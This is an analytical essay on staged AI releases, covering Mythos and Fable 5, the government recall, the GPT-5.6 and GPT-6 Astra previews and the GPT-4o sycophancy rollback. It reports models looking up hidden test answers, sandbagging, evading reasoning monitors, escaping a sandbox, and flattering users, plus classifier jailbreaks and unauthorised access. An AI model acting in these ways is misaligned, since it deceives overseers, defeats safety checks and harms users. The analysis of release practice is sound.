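Microsoft defended its preview by saying that it could not build such a product solely in the lab. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that the company had expected new problems when it invited "a small group of users", and had widened access in steps to learn from them (Microsoft). OpenAI calls a similar approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, studies how people use it and improves the safety measures (Fortune, 2025).

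The argument is partly right. No test suite covers everything that millions of people will ask, and a company that waited for a perfect product would never release one. Gradual release can also be cautious. When OpenAI presented its early caution over GPT-2 as a product of outdated thinking, its former policy chief Miles Brundage objected that the company was rewriting history. He saw GPT-2's staged release as an early example of iterative deployment.

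By contrast, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) argues that companies should keep products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe, and should withdraw products whose risks they can't thoroughly mitigate, because otherwise the public becomes the test group. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, similarly complained of an attitude of releasing products first and fixing them afterwards.

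The demand for full testing is impossible to meet literally, but the objection is convincing about Bing chat. Longer test conversations would probably have exposed its main fault, and users in India had apparently reported similar behaviour already. Microsoft also admitted far more people than it needed to notice the problem. At the assumed fault rate of 0.1%, a thousand people who each held two conversations a day would have produced about two hostile conversations daily, and a million people would have produced about 2,000.

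The case for outside testing is stronger for Claude for Chrome, because a laboratory can't recreate everyone's inbox and browsing habits. But Anthropic still found the most serious known weakness before the pilot began. The 1,000 testers had read about the risk and volunteered, although the people who had emailed them had not. According to Madhyamam, people in India used GPT-4 without knowing it, so they couldn't decide whether to take part or know that their complaints were test results.

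## Release to approved partners: Mythos, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to offer through a waitlist, where people volunteer as testers, so it chose the first users itself. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

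Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

### Why hacking ability led to named users

A request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the company that maintains the program or from someone who wants to break into it. A filter that checks only the text has to allow both requests or block both. Knowing who is asking helps, and a model's developer knows this best when it has vetted every user.

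Early access also lets maintainers start repairs before attackers can use the model, as Z.ai's later preview of GLM-5.3 did.

Anthropic also had no safeguards it trusted to stop misuse by the public. It planned to introduce new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, which would be less dangerous if they failed.

### What the partners could test

Anthropic could scan open-source projects on its own, but it had no access to its partners' private code and couldn't tell which flaws mattered most in their systems. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude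 Opus 4.6.

Outside reviewers also checked how accurate the model's own severity ratings were. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects as high or critical severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, but only 62% were confirmed as high or critical. A benchmark like CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, can't measure how often the model overrates new ones.

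The most useful discovery was that Anthropic could report flaws faster than volunteer maintainers could fix them, which no laboratory test would have shown. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious open-source flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The count was early and probably missed some fixes.

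Partners were much less useful for testing safeguards. A bank that wants to secure its own systems has little reason to spend a week trying to trick the model into helping a criminal. Anthropic could learn from Glasswing what Mythos Preview did for defenders, but a public version would need filters that could withstand attackers, and Anthropic needed red teams to test those.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

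A small group from a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web reports that they apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named other models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group also used information that hackers had taken from the training-data company Mercor.

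Bloomberg revealed the group's access on 21 April, two weeks after it began, and the group could still use the model. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that members had used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that the incident raised questions about how well a limited rollout works.

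This breach did less damage than the Llama leak of 2023 because the group apparently never had the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But one careless organisation is enough to let outsiders in, so the risk grows with the number of organisations that have access. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150. As an invented example, suppose each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting in an outsider. The chance that at least one does so is 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

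### Fable 5 before its launch

The same announcement, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners that day with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, safety classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they detect one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

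The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The details of the testing in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) are less reassuring than the total number of hours.

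Much of the testing for Fable 5 was done on a stand-in, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. A public contest on the stand-in drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of effort and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for a single task. A private contest on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, the success rate could still have been as high as 0.15% per attempt, and an attacker with automated tools can make thousands of attempts. The contestants couldn't use such tools because they had no API access. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

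Anthropic's automated attacker could go back to an earlier point and try again. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. Within a few hours, the UK institute's red team had a jailbreak that worked on single questions. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get Fable 5 to complete several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole one. The institute was still testing Fable 5 on launch day.

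Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 knowing that narrow jailbreaks existed and expecting people to find more. It hoped to make serious ones slow and expensive to develop, and to detect them before they were widely used. It needed records to detect them and to spot attacks split into harmless-looking requests, so it required 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic through other companies' clouds. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* points out that paying customers could opt out of retention with earlier models, and that regulated industries need that option.

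### The recall

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the government intervened. The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and Anthropic's main cloud backer, who had found a way past the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. By shortly after midnight, Fortune had reported that Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

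The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, as well as those abroad. This made it harder to follow than a rule about location, because a provider can block most foreign internet addresses but can't tell a person's citizenship from an address. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. For API traffic, Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship of its customers' users, and it often doesn't know who those users are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need nationality checks.

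The shutdown of Fable 5 went smoothly as a rollback. Anthropic controlled every copy of the model, the shutdown took about seven hours at most, and Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed up. It is harder to judge whether the fault justified the shutdown.

Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Stamos said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry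 saw a factual basis for the government's action.

The comparison with other models is needed for the same reason a canary release needs a control group. A bypass shows that a safeguard failed, but the danger it adds depends on how much more attackers can do with it than without it. On the public evidence, that difference was close to zero.

The government said it feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and gain access to the underlying hacking abilities. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

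Anthropic replied that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop. The company wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. There was some reason to suspect an attack, since Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions and the administration had already ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the directive to push Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home. The security researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy for Anthropic, since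 it had spent months describing its own product as a weapon (Kahn).

### The return and the stricter classifier

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 June | Anthropic says it has yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release |
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches publicly, and Mythos 5 goes to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The government issues its directive, and Anthropic disables both models for all users |
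| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new safety classifier |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier |

More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, the more dangerous configuration with fewer safeguards, while the public was still waiting for Fable 5. This order makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who used the model, and it resembles how Anthropic originally released Mythos.

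Fable's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

The change caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, but even a small one is noticeable in this kind of work. If a programmer's agent sends 200 requests a day and the false-alarm rate rises by half a percentage point, one more request a day goes to the weaker model.

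The classifiers had been strict from the start. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material. Anthropic had made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and says that Amazon's bypass got no further than the margin. If so, the new classifier mostly stops people from doing something that was safe anyway, which makes work harder for honest programmers.

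Anthropic made a similar tradeoff in biology. It launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions routed to Opus, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, told Fortune (2026) that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first because it wanted to release the model quickly. Two months later, a retrained classifier reduced biology fallbacks to Opus by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design was still off limits. Anthropic says that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

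This was a sensible staged rollout by subject. A question sent to Opus by mistake still gets an answer, so those errors did little harm and Anthropic could correct them after launch. Failing to send a dangerous question to Opus might have helped someone make a weapon.

The recall also showed that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's bypass would score very low on added ability. The scale would make another recall like June's less likely if officials accept it, but they may not want to rely on scores that developers give their own products.

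### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order that set up a voluntary process for dealing with such models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that advanced AI makes the country stronger but creates new security problems, and that the government wants to put the best and most secure technology to use quickly against any threat. It rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

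It gave agencies 60 days to design the process, which has three steps.

1. A developer asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability.
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will have it early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

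The text puts the 30 days before the partner stage, though press reports often describe them as a review before public release. The public could therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days. Classified tests may also find problems that a company's own tests miss, because officials know about threats and weaknesses they can't publish. But the developer learns only what officials decide to share, so it may not find out what to fix.

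Trump was due to sign a version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, calls the final text a scaled-back version. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describe it as nearly identical to the May draft. BGR expected some disagreement over the 30 days but thought a voluntary framework was a workable start.

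Anthropic had worked with officials on the approach and did not object to the order. It did object to the directive, which was mandatory and used export-control powers. After June, a company could reasonably doubt that it was safe to decline a voluntary review. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

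Sacks blamed Anthropic for the whole episode. He said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April, told officials about a "cyber weapon called Mythos" and worried everyone, although Sacks granted that the warning was partly true.

### GPT-5.6: about 20 customers, then everyone

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready while Fable 5 was still offline. Sam Altman spoke to Lutnick on 24 June, and two days later OpenAI released the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 customers whose names it had shared with the government. The arrangement was improvised because the order's voluntary framework was still unfinished. The law scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein had already titled their analysis of the order "AI Governance by Phone Call".

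OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for the limited preview and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The company objected that the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the defenders who needed them. It agreed to the preview because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

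OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, about 80 years on a single chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Human red teams tested the model too, and continued during the preview. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the top level of its danger scale.

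METR, an outside research group, tried to estimate how long a task Sol could complete on its own, but found that the model often took shortcuts, such as looking up hidden test answers. This made the result nearly useless. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes.

The preview's stated purpose was to learn whether legitimate users could still work normally. Sol's safeguards sometimes pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and they can interrupt legitimate security work. Approved customers are good judges of whether this has happened because they know what they were trying to do.

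But 20 customers are a small sample, however many requests they send. If a problem affected 14% of all organisations, there would be a 5% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen ones had it, and the real 20 were not chosen at random.

General release began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) says the models opened to ChatGPT and Codex users that day, though access could take 24 hours to reach everyone. The obvious change from the preview was the audience. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published for the general release, describes the models and their safeguards in almost the same words as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) had in June, and doesn't credit the partners with finding any particular fault. The preview may have led to fewer mistaken blocks, the kind of improvement OpenAI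 had hoped for. It also got the model past the government, which was probably its main use.

### GPT-6 Astra: a head start of days

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get access "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers would have access to Astra's most powerful hacking abilities.

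GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests once it saw that Astra might reach this level, so the longest delay came before any partner had access.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes several changes since GPT-5.6. Astra resists jailbreaks better, including in long sessions, and becomes more cautious with users OpenAI has flagged as high risk. OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked. It also monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, looking for harmful actions the model takes on its own. In a simulation on past coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour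 as Sol.

The overview came out on the day the partners got access, so it can't include anything they found. The closest thing in it to a finding from an earlier stage is the set of replayed jailbreaks, which may well have come from hired red teams rather than the GPT-5.6 preview.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the systems that read its written reasoning, Astra sometimes succeeded, including when it deliberately underperformed in tests. This result was worse than before, although OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules in general. Every capability test before launch is somewhat less trustworthy if a model can hide that it is underperforming on purpose.

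Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says businesses got Astra first so they could deal with vulnerabilities. They had only a few days' head start, whereas open-source maintainers had needed two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. The head start is useful mainly if the public version's safeguards hold and keep its most dangerous abilities from attackers while the repairs continue.

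A restricted launch also doesn't help if the model escapes during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and breached Hugging Face's systems. By September, OpenAI was isolating its internal models more strictly and required an alignment evaluation before its staff could use a new model.

### From a preview to permanent tiers

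Partner access started as a temporary stage before general release, but by the autumn it had become a separate channel. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply to use models with fewer blocks. The programme now has three tiers, and Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access tier. A company can keep such a tier open for as long as the public version needs its safeguards.

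Anthropic again announced a Fable and a Mythos model together in its next major launch, with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. In the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

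*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of both models with their safeguards off. The models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the network had no active defenders and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April, that model had only just become the first to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network.

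## Updating a product in daily use: GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first because it knew the model could be dangerous. In April 2025, it had no such worry about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and released it to everyone within two days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The model also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

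OpenAI explained the episode twice. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was short and attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* described in much more detail how the company trains and reviews an update.

### The review before launch

To update GPT-4o, engineers tested many small changes to its training separately, combined the promising ones into a single model and reviewed that model. For the April update, they built many candidates and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The winning candidate was known inside the company as HH.

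| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Fixed prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert trials, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers felt that something was off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus questions about subjects such as suicide and health | Passed |
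| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |

Only the safety evaluations could formally block a launch. They mainly covered deliberate misuse, whereas sycophancy harms the user. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy, even though avoiding it was part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

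The expert trials came closest to catching the sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged it in them and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In a more critical account, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, some of OpenAI's own experts had doubts, but the company launched because the A/B test looked good. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's post of the same name, Willison (2025) considers launching despite those doubts the biggest mistake of the episode.

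### How harmless changes added up

In the last stage of training, the model answers prompts and receives a score for each answer. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

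As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.08 points towards flattery. The frank answer still scores 0.12 points higher with any one change and 0.04 higher with any two, but 0.04 lower with all three. Training favours whichever answer scores higher, so the third small change can reverse the model's behaviour on that kind of prompt, and testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this.

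The thumbs-up signal was probably not the only cause, because OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences for some time. The blogger ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the method in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way were popular but hardly better on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

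### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Altman announced the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but admitted almost at once that it "glazes too much", slang for flattering. Users posted examples, including one in which ChatGPT said a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business idea.

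OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday afternoon, and Altman hoped paid users would get it later that day, according to Fortune.

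OpenAI responded quickly, but each day of delay after the rollout still exposed tens of millions of people to the update. A service with 500 million weekly users has at least 71 million on an average day, because each person uses it at least once a week. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of users for the same period, the daily figure could have been under a million.

The problem might also have taken longer to notice. People in an A/B test usually don't know they have a new version, so they have little reason to report an odd reply. After the full launch, users knew about the update and could compare screenshots. Those who complained online were also more vocal than the average user, and probably knew more about how the model normally behaved.

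The rollback removed only part of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, and Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. A provider that wants to keep some improvements may therefore have to keep some faults as well. If GG was also the control in the A/B test, the test compared two sycophantic models and could not have shown how much more sycophantic both had become than earlier versions.

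OpenAI had an early sign in March, when Altman and other executives got strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. But its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for less than a week, so it can't account for problems that lasted through the spring and summer. The reporting doesn't establish how much any one version contributed.

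### Why the A/B test passed

OpenAI used the A/B test to look for faults in the new version by measuring whether people liked it. They did, partly because it flattered them, so this fault raised the score.

A larger test would have given the same answer with more confidence, because a larger sample reduces only the effect of chance, which was not the problem here. Suppose a new version is less useful, which lowers the share of thumbs-up ratings by one percentage point, but its flattery raises the share by three. The test would show a gain of two points. If about 70% of ratings are positive, the 95% confidence interval for that gain is 0.7 to 3.3 points with 10,000 ratings in each group, and 1.9 to 2.1 points with a million in each.

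OpenAI had also used the same kind of rating to train the model and then to test it. A rise in thumbs-up ratings showed that the training had worked as intended, but it was not independent evidence that training on those ratings was a good choice.

Later experiments support this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more balanced one. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An A/B test based on ratings and return visits would therefore have favoured the sycophantic model, even though it gave worse advice.

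People also choose flattery when they have alternatives. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

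*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.4-mini stuck to correct answers under different system prompts when a user kept arguing.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
| --- | --- |
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| No added instructions | 59.6% |
| Told to agree and validate | 8.7% |

In two further studies with about 400 people, users found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, but each version had only about 50 users per study, so the studies could have missed a modest difference. The lower ratings for the most accurate version suggest that a company that relied on user approval could find it hard to repair a sycophantic model, because the repaired version might lose the A/B test.

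Daily return, another measure on which HH did well, has a similar weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. But a company can't assume that when people use a product more often, it is helping them.

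The remedy is to measure sycophancy directly during the A/B test by having a second model grade a random sample of answers from each group.

### Which reforms OpenAI adopted

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, deception or other behaviour, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also promised sycophancy tests, an optional "alpha" stage for volunteers, and better release notes listing known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

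OpenAI introduced the sycophancy tests with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also graded a random sample of real answers for sycophancy, which it had not done in April's test. It found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

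OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If it used the same kind of grader for training and testing, the results share some of the weakness of the thumbs-up ratings in April. But many users complained that GPT-5 was colder, which gives the results some outside support.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on the new emotional reliance test, and the version released on 3 October scored 0.976, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. GPT-5 had therefore been ChatGPT's default model for two months with a weakness that the earlier tests did not measure.

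OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no launch blocked by a behavioural problem up to August 2026, although a company might not publicise one. They do record that OpenAI rolled back an o4-mini update in June 2025. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected more flagged content less than a week after release. The notes don't mention a volunteer alpha stage.

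OpenAI's release notes have improved. In April 2025 they described HH in a few vague sentences as more proactive and better at guiding conversations. In 2026 they announced even small changes of tone, such as a March update that cut teasers like "You'll never believe…" from GPT-5.3 Instant's answers. OpenAI did not say what caused the teasers, but they invite another message, so a metric that rewards longer conversations could encourage them. But the 2026 entries mostly describe improvements, while two entries from June 2025 list known limitations.

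OpenAI still had strong commercial reasons to please users. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December Altman asked for "better use of user signals". These signals include the one-click feedback that had contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the engagement. The new tests make that belief more plausible than it was in April, but OpenAI will have to act on their results under the same pressure that led it to overrule its expert testers.

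### The withdrawal that users rejected

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default model for 451 days. The next day, after many complaints, Altman said on Reddit that Plus subscribers would get it back. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as Willison records. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on in their work.

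Some of that dependence was practical. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the #keep4o protest. People had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around its answers, and some found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for complex tasks. In 402 posts (27%), users expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, such as treating it as a companion. One user quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* credited it with helping them through anxiety and depression.

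OpenAI was restoring a model it knew was less safe than GPT-5. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer unsatisfactory answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies and did better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. The warmth people missed was closely related to the fault OpenAI had been trying to remove, so the strength of their protest was poor evidence that GPT-4o was good for them. But removing GPT-4o without warning could also hurt people who relied on it.

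In September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. This reduced the risk without removing GPT-4o for everyone. But a person who chose GPT-4o for its manner could be switched to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, and #keep4o protesters objected to this too.

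### Retirement in 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models offered more warmth, better support for creative work and more control over style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said business and education customers could keep using it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

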